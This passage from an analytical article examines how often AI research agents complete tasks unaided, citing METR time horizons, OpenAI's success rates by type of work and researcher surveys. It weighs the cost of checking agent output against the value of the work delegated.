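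Both are far below METR's 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Naam calculates gaps of 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, but he uses horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability rather than METR's measurements. Mythos Preview's measured horizon is about 12 times his OpenAI figure. Much of that difference could come from how human time is defined, if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code. Naam acknowledges that this could account for a gap of up to tenfold. The models also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that METR's figures are wrong. But for a manager deciding what to leave unattended, 15 minutes of work by someone who knows the code is probably a better guide than three hours of work by a newcomer.

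In November, OpenAI also broke down unaided success by type of work. TechRadar, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give these rates between them:

| Type of work | Unaided success |
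|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

If every type of work were like the $400 task, all of them would be worth delegating when a check costs $50 and none when it costs $300. In practice, the costs differ as much as the success rates. A researcher who asks a technical question can often tell within minutes whether the answer solves the problem. Monitoring has the highest success rate, but a missed warning could waste days of expensive computing.

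The rates also come from tasks that researchers chose to delegate. People learn which tasks an agent does well and give it more of them, or become more ambitious and give it harder ones. OpenAI warns that such changes may account for part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae. An outsider who delegated tasks at random would probably see lower rates.

### The case for agents that fail half the time

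A person's time is often scarcer than money for agent runs, and then even a 50 percent success rate can save a lot of work if the results are quick to check. Someone who needs half an hour to check each four-hour task can check 16 in an eight-hour day. At 50 percent success, eight of them are good, which is 32 hours' worth of work for eight hours of checking and $320 in runs. If each check takes three hours, the same person checks fewer than three tasks and gets about five hours' worth of work, less than they would have done alone.

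OpenAI's researchers increasingly work like the first of these people. By mid-October, more than two thirds of them ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Many of the tasks, such as extra experiments, may be ones nobody would otherwise have done. If so, a failure wastes only the run and the time spent checking it, and nobody has to redo the work.

In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, for three months to keep access to the leading coding agents. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. These were hypothetical choices by people at the company that makes the agents, but their answers would be hard to explain if half-reliable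 agents were mostly a burden to check.

There are also some signs of this in how people work. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Troubleshooting suits an unreliable agent because researchers can check a fix by running the experiment. Anthropic's account of its own research points to the same division of labour. By Naam's reading, its models collaborate on or lead more than 90 percent of research and development tasks but complete none autonomously.

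Spending is weaker evidence of value. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to more than $600 a day in mid-August and about $2,400 a day in October. At the $100 an hour in the example, $2,400 would pay for three days of human work, so the agents would have to save the researcher three days of work every day to cover their price through labour savings alone. OpenAI's researchers may be worth far more than $100 an hour, and running the agents may cost the company less than its list prices. But the researchers don't pay for the agents themselves, and OpenAI cautions that neither more code nor more experiments translates directly into faster research.
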